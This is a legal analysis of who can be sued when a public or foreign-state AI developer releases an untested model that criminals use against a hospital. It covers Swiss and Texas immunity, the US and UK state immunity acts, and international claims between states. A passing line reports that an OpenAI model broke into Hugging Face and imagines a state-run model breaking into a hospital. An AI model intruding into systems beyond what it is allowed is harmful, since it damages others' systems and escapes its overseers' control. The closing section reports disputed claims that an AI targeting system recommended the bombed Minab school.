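Swiss lawmakers have been stricter about some other research. The Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 30 September 2011 on Research involving Human Beings* (2011) makes anyone who runs a research project on people liable for the damage participants suffer in connection with it, subject to exemptions. Participants in a drug trial therefore have a clearer claim than the hospital's patients, even though only the participants agreed to take part in research.

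### When a US university counts as the state

Most American public universities belong to a state, so the Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover them. States have their own sovereign immunity, which JURIST's *US Supreme Court rules NJ Transit cannot claim state sovereign immunity* (2026) traces to the Eleventh Amendment and later court decisions. Most states have partly waived it by passing tort claims acts.

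A state's immunity extends to any body that counts as an "arm of the state". In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), a dispute over a job at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Supreme Court asked whether the state was legally liable for a judgment, not who would eventually pay it. The Department of Energy's promise to cover the university's losses therefore did not affect the university's immunity.

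The Court clarified the test in March 2026 in *Galette v. New Jersey Transit*. Buses run by New Jersey's public transit agency had injured Jeffrey Colt in Manhattan and Cedric Galette in Philadelphia, and the agency claimed the state's immunity in both lawsuits. The Court unanimously rejected that claim (Howe, *Supreme Court rules that New Jersey Transit can be sued in other states*). New Jersey had set the agency up as a corporation that could sue and be sued, own property, make contracts and borrow, and the state was not liable for its debts. It did not matter that state law called the agency an "instrumentality of the State", or that the governor could veto its decisions. In August, eight years after the accident, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania sent Galette's claim back to a trial court (*Galette v. NJ Transit*, 2026).

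Universities that states set up as corporations may now be more exposed to lawsuits. California's constitution, for example, makes the University of California's governing board a corporation with the power to sue and be sued, so plaintiffs could argue that older rulings treating the university as part of the state no longer hold.

In *Nilsen v. University of Washington* (2026), the Ninth Circuit let the university keep its immunity when former employees, dismissed for not taking a COVID-19 vaccine, sued it for violating their civil rights. The employees pointed out that the territorial legislature had founded the university as a corporation in 1863. But the new state's legislature founded it again in 1890 without the corporate language, and the judges inferred that the state had chosen to make the university part of itself. The judges also noted that state law still treats it as an agency,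 and they could not say clearly who was liable for its debts.

Arm-of-the-state status matters most to victims in other states. Gilbert Hyatt, an inventor who had moved from California to Nevada, sued California's tax agency in Nevada over how it had audited him, and a jury awarded him nearly $500 million. In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a state is immune from private lawsuits in another state's courts unless it consents, and Hyatt lost what remained of his award. If attackers used a University of Washington model against a hospital in Oregon, the patients' families could not sue the university in Oregon.

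People harmed by a public university's model could sue in Washington, where the state has accepted liability for its torts as if it were a private person, with no general cap. An arm of the state can therefore be a fairly ordinary defendant in its own state's courts, to a degree that depends on the state's tort claims act.

### The hospital example in Texas

Texas has consented to much less. The Texas Tort Claims Act is part of the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*. It makes a state body liable for negligence in two main situations:

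- injury, death or property damage from the use of a motor-driven vehicle or motor-driven equipment
- injury or death from a condition or use of tangible property or land.

Suppose the University of Texas at Austin skips the test and publishes the model, and the hospital is in Dallas. Model weights are not a vehicle and probably not tangible property. In *University of Texas Medical Branch v. York* (1994), the Texas Supreme Court held that information in a patient's medical records was not tangible, even though it was written down. The families could point to the computers the university used, but those did not injure anyone.

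Plaintiffs would also have to show that the university itself "used" the property. In *San Antonio State Hospital v. Cowan* (2004), a psychiatric patient killed himself with his suspenders and part of a walker, which the hospital had let him keep. The court held that the hospital had not used these items because it had only given him access to them. On that reasoning, a university that publishes a model gives criminals access to it but does not itself use it to cause harm.

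A public university in Texas can be liable for carelessness that enables a crime if the carelessness involves a building. In *Delaney v. University of Houston* (1992), an intruder raped a student after the university failed to repair a broken lock on her dormitory. The Texas Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising from intentional torts, but the Texas Supreme Court held that this did not protect the university, because the student was suing over its own failure to fix the door. Texas law probably gives no similar remedy when a university carelessly fails to test a model that breaks into hospital computer systems.

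The Act also excludes claims over a failure to do something that the law does not require. This exclusion is somewhat like the federal discretionary function exception, and it would probably cover a failure to run a test that appeared only in the university's own plan.

Even if the families overcame all this, the state would owe at most $250,000 for one person's injury or death and $500,000 for a single occurrence, so each of the three families would get about $167,000. The cap on property damage is $100,000, so the hospital could recover at most that much of its $40 million repair bill, and only if a vehicle or motor-driven equipment had caused the damage. The legislature has not amended the section containing these caps since the 1990s. It must also appropriate the money for any judgment against an uninsured state university.

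Claimants have six months from the incident to notify the university, unless it already knows of the injury. The families might need longer to learn which model the attackers used.

Families in Oklahoma would face the same limits, because *Hyatt* would force them to sue in Texas. They would do better if the university had released the model through a separate non-profit corporation that was liable for its own debts. Under *Galette*, they could sue that corporation in Oklahoma, although it might own very little.

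Texas protects its cities less than its state universities. The Act does not cover a city's abnormally dangerous activities, so its caps do not apply to them. If courts accepted Porcaro's argument that advanced AI is ultrahazardous, a city that published a model could owe full damages, while a state university that published the same model would keep its protection.

### Suing the researchers

Under Swiss law, victims cannot sue the official who harmed them. The university can recover the compensation it paid from an employee who acted deliberately or with gross negligence, so a researcher who hid a failed safety test could owe a large sum. The Apertus contributors also include staff of cantonal universities and of a research institute in Austria. If their work is not a task for the Confederation, their protection depends on the law of their own canton or country.

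In Texas, a victim who sues the university gives up any claim against its employees over the same matter. If the victim instead sues an employee for work done on the job and the employee requests dismissal, the victim must normally switch to suing the university within 30 days or lose the case. In *Franka v. Velasquez* (2011), which concerned a baby injured during delivery, the Texas Supreme Court applied this rule to doctors at a state medical school and held that it protects employees even when the Act gives no claim against their employer. If the Act gave the hospital's families no claim, they could sue neither the university nor its employees.

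The Texas rule covers only people whom the university pays and whose work it has the right to control. A volunteer or unpaid student who helped to release the model could be an ordinary defendant, with less money than anyone else involved. Texas also covers some judgments against its public servants, but the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* (2022) generally limits this coverage to $100,000 per person and $300,000 per occurrence for injuries and deaths.

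### Open research and powerful weights

Universities have a good argument for some protection, because they gain little from the models they publish. According to CSCS, the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without relying on commercial providers, and a Basel news site uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. In Shavell's terms, a company that must pay for harm can set that cost against its revenue. A university that must pay for harm but earns nothing from the benefits may publish too little, even when the public gains far more than it loses. Open models also let outside researchers look for flaws that a company might not disclose.

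ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus, and then a more capable version, while subject to a Swiss liability law with no cap and no general fault requirement. This suggests that liability does not automatically stop public universities from releasing models. But no known claim over an AI model has tested that law, and the universities may have thought the risk too small to worry about.

The objection to immunity is that it depends on who publishes a model, not on what the model can do. Texas gives the same protection to a translation model as to one that can shut down hospitals. A company that feared lawsuits could also pay a state university to train and publish a model for it. The families could still sue the company for its own carelessness, but they would have to prove that it was involved in skipping the test.

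The benefits of open research are also a reason for the public to pay for its accidents instead of leaving victims to bear the cost. Under the Swiss backstop, the Confederation pays what a university cannot.

Lawmakers could also limit liability instead of abolishing it. Switzerland's *Federal Act on the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority* makes the financial regulator liable only if it breaches a fundamental duty and the loss was not caused by a supervised firm's own breach. A similar law could make universities liable only when they publish a model above a set level of capability without running specified tests. Universities would not be liable for small research models, and victims of a powerful one could identify a clear duty that the university had breached. The threshold would need frequent revision as models improve. In Texas, the legislature would also have to waive immunity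 for harm caused by software, because a new duty to test would not by itself let anyone sue.

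## Foreign state developers in US and British courts

Foreign governments are protected from lawsuits in other countries' courts, much as a Texas state university is protected from lawsuits in Oklahoma's courts. Until the middle of the 20th century, most courts refused almost any lawsuit against a foreign state. Most countries now follow a narrower rule, which makes a state immune for acts of government but not for commercial activity. The United States adopted that rule in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, and the United Kingdom did so in the State Immunity Act 1978. Both laws also allow some claims for deaths, injuries and damaged property.

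Falcon, a family of open-weight models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, illustrates how US and British law might treat a foreign state developer. The European Open Source AI Index describes the Institute as part of the emirate government's Advanced Technology Research Council. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023) reports that the council made the model's weights available for research and commercial use in May 2023. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) describes one of the more recent releases, a small reasoning model.

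Nothing suggests the Institute skipped a safety test, and a model with 7 billion parameters is unlikely to help anyone shut down a hospital network. For the hospital example, suppose the Institute publishes a far more capable Falcon without testing it for misuse, and criminals use it to attack a hospital in Ohio or Leeds. No known US or British ruling concerns an AI model that a foreign state developed.

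### Which developers count as the state

Under the US Act, a foreign state is immune unless an exception applies. The Act defines a foreign state to include its political subdivisions, such as the emirate of Abu Dhabi, and its agencies and instrumentalities. An agency or instrumentality is a separate legal person that is either an "organ" of the state or a company in which the state owns most of the shares. It cannot be an American company or one formed under the law of a third country.

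Congress did not define "organ". Appeals courts consider whether the state created the body for a national purpose, supervises it, staffs it with public employees and gives it exclusive rights, and how the state's own law treats it. In Missouri's lawsuit against China over COVID-19, an appeals court treated the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as organs. The Technology Innovation Institute would probably qualify too, since it belongs to a government council and builds Falcon as part of a national strategy. If it were not a separate legal entity, it would count as part of the Abu Dhabi government, whose property is harder to seize.

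The share test is simpler. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state must own the majority of the shares directly. Farm workers from Latin America had sued over a pesticide, and Dole brought in two Israeli chemical makers that Israel had owned only through other companies. Before that ruling, one appeals court had protected only the first tier of companies and another had protected every tier below it as well, according to *The Immunity of Foreign Subsidiaries under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act* (Lang and Bales, 2015).

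The Court also held in *Dole* that ownership is judged as of the day the lawsuit is filed. A government could therefore bring a laboratory under the Act by buying it after an accident but before the victims sue.

China's government directly owns China Telecom's parent company, so the parent passes the share test. The AI subsidiary that develops TeleChat fails it because the government owns the subsidiary only indirectly. The subsidiary could still claim to be an organ of the state, perhaps by arguing that its work on Chinese chips is a national project, but a commercial subsidiary has a weaker claim than a government research institute.

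A minority stake does not satisfy the share test either. France's public investment bank has invested in the AI company Mistral, but Mistral would still be an ordinary defendant, as would an American company in which the US government held a small stake. Influence without ownership seldom qualifies a company for immunity. The national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates has chaired G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, but a court would want evidence that the state supervises the company's work for a public purpose.

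Victims do not always benefit when a developer falls outside the Act. A private foreign company can ask a US court to dismiss a case because the company has too little connection with the country. In *CC/Devas v. Antrix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act does not require such a connection in suits against foreign states, but left open whether the Constitution does.

### Is giving a model away commercial?

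The Act's main exception is for commercial activity. It applies when a lawsuit is based on:

- commercial activity that the foreign state carries on in the United States
- an act in the United States connected with its commercial activity elsewhere
- an act abroad, connected with commercial activity abroad, that has a direct effect in the United States.

*Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992) explains what "commercial" means under the U.S. Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act. Argentina had issued bonds during a currency crisis and then postponed paying them. It argued that protecting its currency was an act of government. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the Act requires courts to judge conduct by its nature, not its purpose, and private companies also issue bonds.

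Abu Dhabi's reasons for publishing Falcon are therefore irrelevant. The Institute's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, told Computer Weekly that the models support a vision of the country as a source of AI breakthroughs and not only a consumer of them. A judge would instead ask what kind of act publishing a model is. Companies such as Arcee AI also publish weights, which favours the families. But under *Weltover* the conduct must be of a kind that private parties use to trade, and the Institute can reply that giving a model away is not trade.

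Its other dealings weaken that reply. When the council made Falcon 40B openly available, its investment arm offered to back viable ideas that came from using the model. Amazon (2025) announced that the Institute already offered several Falcon models through Amazon's cloud service. The free release looks like part of a plan to win users and business, a common reason companies give software away.

The families would also have to show that their lawsuit is based on the commercial activity. Carol Sachs, a Californian, bought a European rail pass from a travel agent in Massachusetts. She fell onto the tracks while boarding a train in Innsbruck and lost both legs. In *OBB Personenverkehr v. Sachs* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Austria's state railway was immune because the core of her complaint was the unsafe boarding in Austria, not the sale in the United States.

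Sales of Falcon on Amazon's cloud would likewise not help families whose attackers had downloaded a free copy, because their core complaint is that staff in Abu Dhabi skipped a test and published the weights. The families could argue that the Institute published the weights in the United States, since it posts its models on the website of an American company, Hugging Face. If that failed, they would need to prove a direct effect. *Weltover* defines this as an effect that follows as an immediate consequence of the defendant's activity, and some lower courts add that nothing may come in between, as the criminals do in the hospital example.

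A hospital that paid for Falcon through Amazon and received dangerous treatment advice would have a much better claim, because the Institute would have sold a service to an American customer and the injury would have resulted from using it.

### Spyware from Ethiopia

A separate exception covers other torts that cause death, injury or property damage in the United States. Congress excluded discretionary functions from it, using language from the Federal Tort Claims Act, and courts apply the *Berkovitz* and *Gaubert* test to both. A manager at the Institute who had the power to drop the misuse test would probably be exercising discretion in dropping it, as would a manager at the Department of Energy.

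A foreign state's immunity for its officials' discretionary decisions does not cover serious crimes. In 1976 agents of Chile's military government killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador, with a car bomb in Washington. A federal judge held in 1980 that Chile was not immune. But skipping a safety test is not a crime in itself, so this limit would rarely help the victims of a careless AI developer.

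Courts have also restricted where the tort can happen, which would defeat the hospital claim even if nobody had any discretion. An Ethiopian-born American using the name Kidane alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer in Maryland with spyware and watched him from abroad. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his lawsuit in *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2016). Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) notes that the judge refused to apply the discretionary function rule to alleged crimes, but ruled against Kidane because of where the tort had happened.

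The appeals court agreed in 2017. Judge Henderson wrote in *John Doe v. The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* that the exception covers only a tort "occurring entirely in the United States". Ethiopia's agents had formed their plan and sent the spyware from abroad, so the exception did not apply even though the computer and its owner were in Maryland. The Letelier case differed because the bombers had acted in Washington.

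Hayward (2017), in *Misinterpreting the 'Entire Tort' Requirement of the FSIA's Noncommercial Tort Exception*, calls the decision a dramatic and unexplained departure from precedent. The Act's wording gives him some support, because it expressly requires the injury, but not the wrongful act, to occur in the United States. Until a court or Congress adopts his reading, a state that injures Americans through a computer has an advantage over one that sends a person. The Institute's staff were in Abu Dhabi when they skipped the test, so the Ohio families could not use this exception.

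In 2016, Congress passed the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act, which made the location of the wrongful act irrelevant for some terrorist attacks. The Act would not help the families even if the attackers were terrorists, because it excludes claims based on an omission or mere negligence.

### The British Act and the Bahrain case

The State Immunity Act has no discretionary function exception. Under the Act, a body that is legally separate from a foreign government is immune only for acts done "in the exercise of sovereign authority", and only if the state itself would have been immune. The same rule applies to members of a federation, such as Abu Dhabi, unless the British government orders otherwise.

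English courts ask whether a private person could have done the act. In *Kuwait Airways v. Iraqi Airways* (1995), Iraq's state airline flew captured aircraft out of Kuwait on government orders and later put them into its own fleet. The House of Lords held that the airline was immune for removing the aircraft, which was part of the invasion, but not for using them afterward. Publishing a model is more like using the aircraft than removing them, so the families in Leeds could probably sue the Institute without relying on an exception to immunity. They would need the court's permission to serve the claim on a defendant abroad, and would still have to prove negligence and causation.

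The defence would be stronger if a foreign army or intelligence agency had developed the model. The families would then have to rely on section 5 of the Act, which lifts immunity for deaths, injuries and damage to tangible property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". The section covers sovereign acts as well as ordinary ones. Until 2026, it was unsettled whether someone in another country could commit an act in the United Kingdom through a computer.

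Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, Bahraini activists living in Britain, allege that agents of Bahrain infected their computers with spyware from around 2011. They say they suffered psychiatric harm when they learned of it in 2014. The agents probably worked from outside Britain, through a server in Bahrain. On July 27, 2026, the UK Supreme Court held by three to two in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026) that Bahrain was not immune.

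The dispute centred on a European treaty that the 1978 Act was meant to let Britain join. The treaty removes immunity only if the person who caused the injury was present in the country at the time. Section 5 omits this condition. The majority treated the omission as deliberate and held that an act "in the United Kingdom" can include one carried out by automated or remote means. It compared the hacking to an explosion caused by a drone that a foreign state controls from abroad.

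Lord Leggatt replied in dissent that people act where they are, even if the effects appear elsewhere, so an agent who types a command in Bahrain acts in Bahrain. He found no example of any state allowing such claims when the agent was outside its territory, and thought the ruling put Britain in breach of international law. Lord Burrows also dissented. WilmerHale's *UK Supreme Court Holds That Foreign States Carrying Out Spyware and Hacking* (2026) calls the decision controversial. The drone example is difficult for the dissenters, though, because on their reading a state that bombed London by remote control would seem to be immune from its victims' claims.

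The Court decided the case on assumed facts, so the two men still have to prove that Bahrain hacked them. Lawfare reports that, in a related case, the High Court ruled in 2026 for Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident in Britain who said that Saudi Arabia had put spyware on his phone. Saudi Arabia had stopped defending the claim.

*Shehabi* would be little help if criminals used weights that a foreign army had published, because nobody working for the army would have operated the criminals' copy of the model. Bahrain's agents allegedly operated the spyware themselves. The ruling matters far more for AI agents that a state runs itself. If a foreign state ran a model from its own territory and the model broke into a hospital in Leeds, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a British court would probably treat the intrusion as an act in Britain. If the hospital were in Ohio, an American court would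 probably find the state immune under *Doe*, unless the families could link the intrusion to commercial activity.

| What the Institute does from Abu Dhabi | US court | British court |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes weights that criminals use against a hospital | Probably immune | Probably not immune, because private companies publish models too |
| Runs a model that breaks into a hospital's network | Probably immune unless the activity is commercial | Probably not immune |
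| Sells a hospital a service that injures patients | Probably not immune | Not immune |

### Missouri's judgment against China

In April 2020 Missouri sued China, the Communist Party, three ministries and commissions, the governments of Hubei and Wuhan, and two research bodies over COVID-19. Its claims included public nuisance, abnormally dangerous activity and carelessly letting the virus spread. A federal judge dismissed all the claims, and in 2024 an appeals court revived only one, which accused China of hoarding masks and other protective equipment. The court classed the hoarding as commercial because private traders also buy and withhold goods. The claims most like a lawsuit over a dangerous AI release remained dismissed.

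China did not appear, and in March 2025 the judge entered a default judgment of $24.49 billion. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit*, Missouri's expert estimated that the state would lose $8.04 billion in tax revenue by 2051, and the state had spent an extra $123 million on equipment. The judge tripled these losses, as antitrust law allows. The post calls the estimate fanciful because the judge did not discuss how to separate the effect of hoarding from everything else that spread the virus in Missouri. It also doubts that the tripling is lawful against the Chinese state itself, because the Act bars punitive damages against foreign states.

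The Act allows punitive damages against agencies and instrumentalities. Weil's proposal to use such damages for catastrophic risks could therefore in principle apply to the Institute, but not to the US Department of Energy.

A foreign state's property has its own immunity, which is broader than the state's immunity from suit. A claimant who wins under the commercial activity exception can seize a state's commercial property in the United States only if the state used that property for the activity in dispute, so Missouri would have to find Chinese assets used to hoard masks. The rule is looser for a state's agencies and instrumentalities. If the Chinese Academy of Sciences does business in the United States, Missouri could seize any of its property there.

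But Missouri had served its lawsuit on the two research bodies by email, which Transnational Litigation Blog argues is invalid under both the Act and an international convention. In November 2025 the Missouri Attorney General's Office announced that it was sending the judgment to six defendants as a step towards seizing "Chinese-owned assets", but the two research bodies were not among them. The blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) infers that Missouri may have accepted that the email service was defective, which would mean it gave up on the defendants whose property was easiest to reach.

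Victims generally cannot substitute China's state-owned companies for the state itself. In *Bancec* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should normally treat a state and its companies as separate, unless the state controls a company so closely that it is merely the state's agent, or separating them would cause fraud or injustice. In *Walters v. Industrial & Commercial Bank of China* (2011), a couple had won a $10 million default judgment against China after a Chinese-made rifle killed their son in a hunting accident. An appeals court refused to let them collect from state-owned banks in New York. Letelier's family similarly failed to collect from Chile's national airline.

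Creditors occasionally overcome this separation. In 2019 a federal appeals court let Crystallex, a Canadian mining company with a claim against Venezuela, pursue the American holdings of Venezuela's state oil company because the government controlled the company so extensively. Proving that kind of control takes years, and it helps a creditor only if the state company has valuable assets to seize.

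Missouri is not known to have recovered anything. Mississippi won a similar default judgment for more than $25 billion in November 2025 and faces the same obstacles. On August 31, 2026, Hubei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked the Missouri court to cancel its judgment, according to *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026) in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. Missouri replied that the challenge came too late. No ruling on the challenge was known as of early December.

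### China's own immunity law

China traditionally held that foreign states were immune from almost every lawsuit. Its Foreign State Immunity Law, in force since January 2024, adopts the narrower rule and allows claims over commercial activity and some injuries. For injury claims, Article 9 requires that the foreign state's act took place in China. If criminals used a US government model against a hospital in Wuhan, the victims' families would face much the same difficulty as Kidane, because the government published the model from the United States.

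Article 21 lets China reduce a foreign state's immunity if that state's courts give China less protection than Chinese law would. Wuhan's government and the two research bodies might be able to use it in their own lawsuit, which accuses Missouri and its attorneys general of damaging their reputations with false claims about the pandemic. The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) reported in November that a Wuhan court had accepted the case. The plaintiffs want an apology and, according to one newspaper, 356 billion yuan.

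According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit*, the plaintiffs suing Missouri are likely to struggle to collect because the state probably has no property in China, but China could seize American government assets in response if American courts let Missouri seize Chinese ones. A US judge deciding whether to stretch an exception to immunity for the hospital's families would have to consider that American agencies also publish models abroad.

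### Collecting from the Institute

If the Ohio families overcome all this and win damages against the Institute under the commercial activity exception, they can seize any of its property in the United States, provided it does business there. That property could include money that Amazon owes it, but a research body that gives most of its models away may own very little in the country. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds have large American investments, but *Bancec* would normally prevent the families from seizing them.

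The families would fare worse if a court decided that the Institute was part of the Abu Dhabi government, because they could then take only property that the government had used in releasing the model. In Britain, a legally separate institute that was not immune could lose its assets like any private debtor, but it might own as little there as in the United States.

Abu Dhabi could easily afford the hospital's $40 million in repairs and compensation for three deaths. It might choose to pay because it wants American and British companies to build on its models, but the families could not force it to.

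## International claims between states

If no court will hear a claim from the families of a hospital's patients, their own government can still demand compensation from the state that built the AI model. Governments have seldom made such claims over technological accidents, and the best-known case concerns a satellite.

### The satellite that fell on Canada

Cosmos 954 was a Soviet surveillance satellite that carried a small nuclear reactor. In January 1978 it fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across hundreds of kilometres of northern Canada. The area was nearly empty and nobody was hurt, so most of Canada's loss was the cost of finding and removing the debris, about C$14 million.

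Canada and the Soviet Union had both joined the 1972 Space Liability Convention. *Convention on International Liability for Damage*, a copy of the text from Japan's space agency, JAXA, makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Canada therefore did not have to show that Soviet engineers were careless. A state that pays for or hosts a launch also counts as a launching state, so governments are liable for damage from private rockets as well as their own.

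The Convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. Cleanup costs are not on that list, so Canada argued that radioactive debris had made its land unfit for use. In early 1979 it claimed about C$6 million. According to *After the Fall*, an analysis of the Canadian claim, this covered only Canada's additional costs, without interest. Negotiations took most of 1980. In the protocol of April 2, 1981, which UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities* reproduces, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement" without expressly admitting liability. Canada received half of what it claimed and about a fifth of what it spent.

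If the talks had failed, either country could have called for a three-member commission, but its award would have bound them only if both had agreed. *The “Liability Convention” in a Clash with Practice* concludes from the settlement that states have never really used the Convention. No other formal claim under it is known. Even so, Canada began negotiations in a strong legal position because the treaty had already settled the question of fault.

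No similar treaty is known for AI. A government whose citizens were harmed by another state's model would have to rely on the general rules of international law, which normally require it to show that the other state did something wrong.

### When conduct counts as a state's

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the rules for holding states responsible in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for conduct that counts in law as its own, which lawyers call attribution, and that breaches one of its international obligations. It must make full reparation by restoring what it can, paying for the rest and, where money is not enough, apologising or acknowledging the breach.

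The Articles attribute conduct to a state mainly in these situations:

- An organ of the state acted, such as a ministry or an army. Its conduct counts even if an official disobeyed orders.
- A body that is not an organ used public power that the law had given it, as when a private company runs a prison.
- Private people acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, takes a narrow view of when a state is responsible for the acts of a group it supports. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because nobody had proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they happened.

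Under the Articles, whether a state must have been careless to be responsible depends on the obligation. Some obligations require a result, and others require only reasonable effort, or "due diligence".

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

The main obligation that a dangerous AI release might breach is the duty to use due diligence to prevent serious harm in other countries. It grew out of two disputes, the first over fumes from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration and accepted responsibility for the damage. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury.

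The other dispute began in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Since Albania alone controlled its waters, and Britain could not collect evidence there, the court allowed Britain to prove Albania's knowledge by inference. A claimant government would want the same latitude if a foreign ministry kept its AI test records secret. Albania refused to pay the award of about £844,000, and the two countries did not settle the matter until the 1990s.

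The ICJ has since made this duty more specific. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on a river between Uruguay and Argentina, it said that states must assess the environmental impact of industrial projects that risk significant harm across a border. In 2015 it found that Costa Rica had built a road beside a river on the Nicaraguan border without the required assessment. The court declared that Costa Rica had broken the law but awarded Nicaragua no money, because Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm.

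In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an influential but non-binding advisory opinion on climate change. It described due diligence as a stringent standard that depends on the state's means, the available science and international standards. A state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies, even though their emissions are not its own conduct. Compensation requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and the injury.

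These cases concern fumes, mines, rivers and the atmosphere. Governments disagree about whether the duty applies in the same way to harm that travels through computer networks. France and Germany, for example, think it does. Britain has said that state practice does not yet support a specific rule of due diligence in cyberspace, and a 2015 UN expert report endorsed by the General Assembly lists a similar norm as voluntary.

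### The hospital example across a border

Suppose the US Department of Energy publishes the weights without running the misuse test, and the hospital is in Toronto. The Federal Tort Claims Act bars claims over injuries abroad, so the families cannot sue the department, and Canada takes up their case.

If federal officials skipped the test, Canada can easily attribute the failure to the United States, because their department is an organ of the state. Whether a manager had the power to waive the test does not matter here, though it could decide a suit in an American court. Breach is harder to establish. International law has no general rule against carelessness, so Canada would have to persuade the United States or a court that the duty of due diligence covers software and required the test. Its best comparison is the Costa Rican road case, since a misuse test, like an impact assessment, is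 meant to identify harm before a project goes ahead. The United States could answer that the assessment rule belongs to environmental law, and that no international standard specifies which tests a model must pass.

If China Telecom's AI subsidiary published the model instead, its decisions would probably not count as China's. The Commission's commentary on the Articles treats state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they are exercising public power or the state directs the conduct. A ministry's written order to release the model by a certain date could count as such direction. Without an order like that, Canada would have to argue that China failed to supervise the company, the same claim it would have against the United States over a careless release by a private laboratory.

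The criminals' attack is not attributable to the state that published the model. That state gave them a tool, as the United States gave weapons to the contras, and it has even less control over strangers who download a file. If the attackers worked for an intelligence agency, Canada would have a much simpler claim against that agency's government, provided it could prove who they were.

Canada would also have to show, without usage logs, that the skipped test led to the deaths. The ICJ has been flexible about such proof in one extreme case. Uganda occupied the Ituri region of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and failed to stop abuses there by others. In 2022 the court required Uganda to prove that particular injuries in Ituri did not result from that failure. It awarded $325 million for the whole conflict, although Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. Canada's case would differ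 because Uganda controlled the territory where the injuries occurred, while a ministry does not control what happens after it publishes a model.

### Why victims depend on their government

The families in Toronto cannot bring this claim themselves. When a government takes up an injury to its citizens, which lawyers call diplomatic protection, international law treats the claim as the government's own. The government can refuse to bring the claim, trade it for something else or settle it for half, as Canada did over Cosmos 954. No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union for the fallout from the Chernobyl reactor in 1986, although it contaminated farmland across Europe. The French insurer that asked its foreign ministry to take its case against Algeria to the ICJ received no reply.

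Victims must normally try the other country's courts before their own state can claim for them. The US Act's bar on claims for foreign injuries would help Canada meet this rule, since nobody has to pursue a remedy that does not exist. The Space Liability Convention does not require victims to go to court first. It also lets a state claim for foreigners injured on its territory if their own governments do not, whereas diplomatic protection normally covers only a state's own nationals.

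A government that brings a claim still needs a court that can hear it, and the ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, through a treaty, a general declaration or an agreement about the particular case. The United States withdrew its general declaration after Nicaragua sued it in the 1980s, and China does not have one. Canada could therefore take the United States to the ICJ only with American agreement or under a treaty that covered the dispute. The two countries agreed to arbitrate the Trail smelter dispute, but Canada had already accepted that it owed something.

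### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck a primary school in the southern city of Minab. UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Other counts range from 156 to more than 170, with the higher figure coming from Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The US military was choosing targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and suggests targets. Maven ran Anthropic's Claude model among other software.

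The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The United States is the only country in the war known to fire Tomahawks, the type of missile that hit the school, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. A preliminary military inquiry reportedly blamed old data. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but between 2013 and 2016 it gained its own fence, public entrances and a painted sports field. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base, and officers used that listing without checking it against current images. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

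The role of AI in the school strike is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who said in March that analysts had put the compound on a target list maintained for decades and that software might well have caught the mistake. Later reports point to the systems as well as the people. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst noted the changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because databases were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, officials ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own targeting platform to recheck old intelligence. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according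 to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but the retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision.

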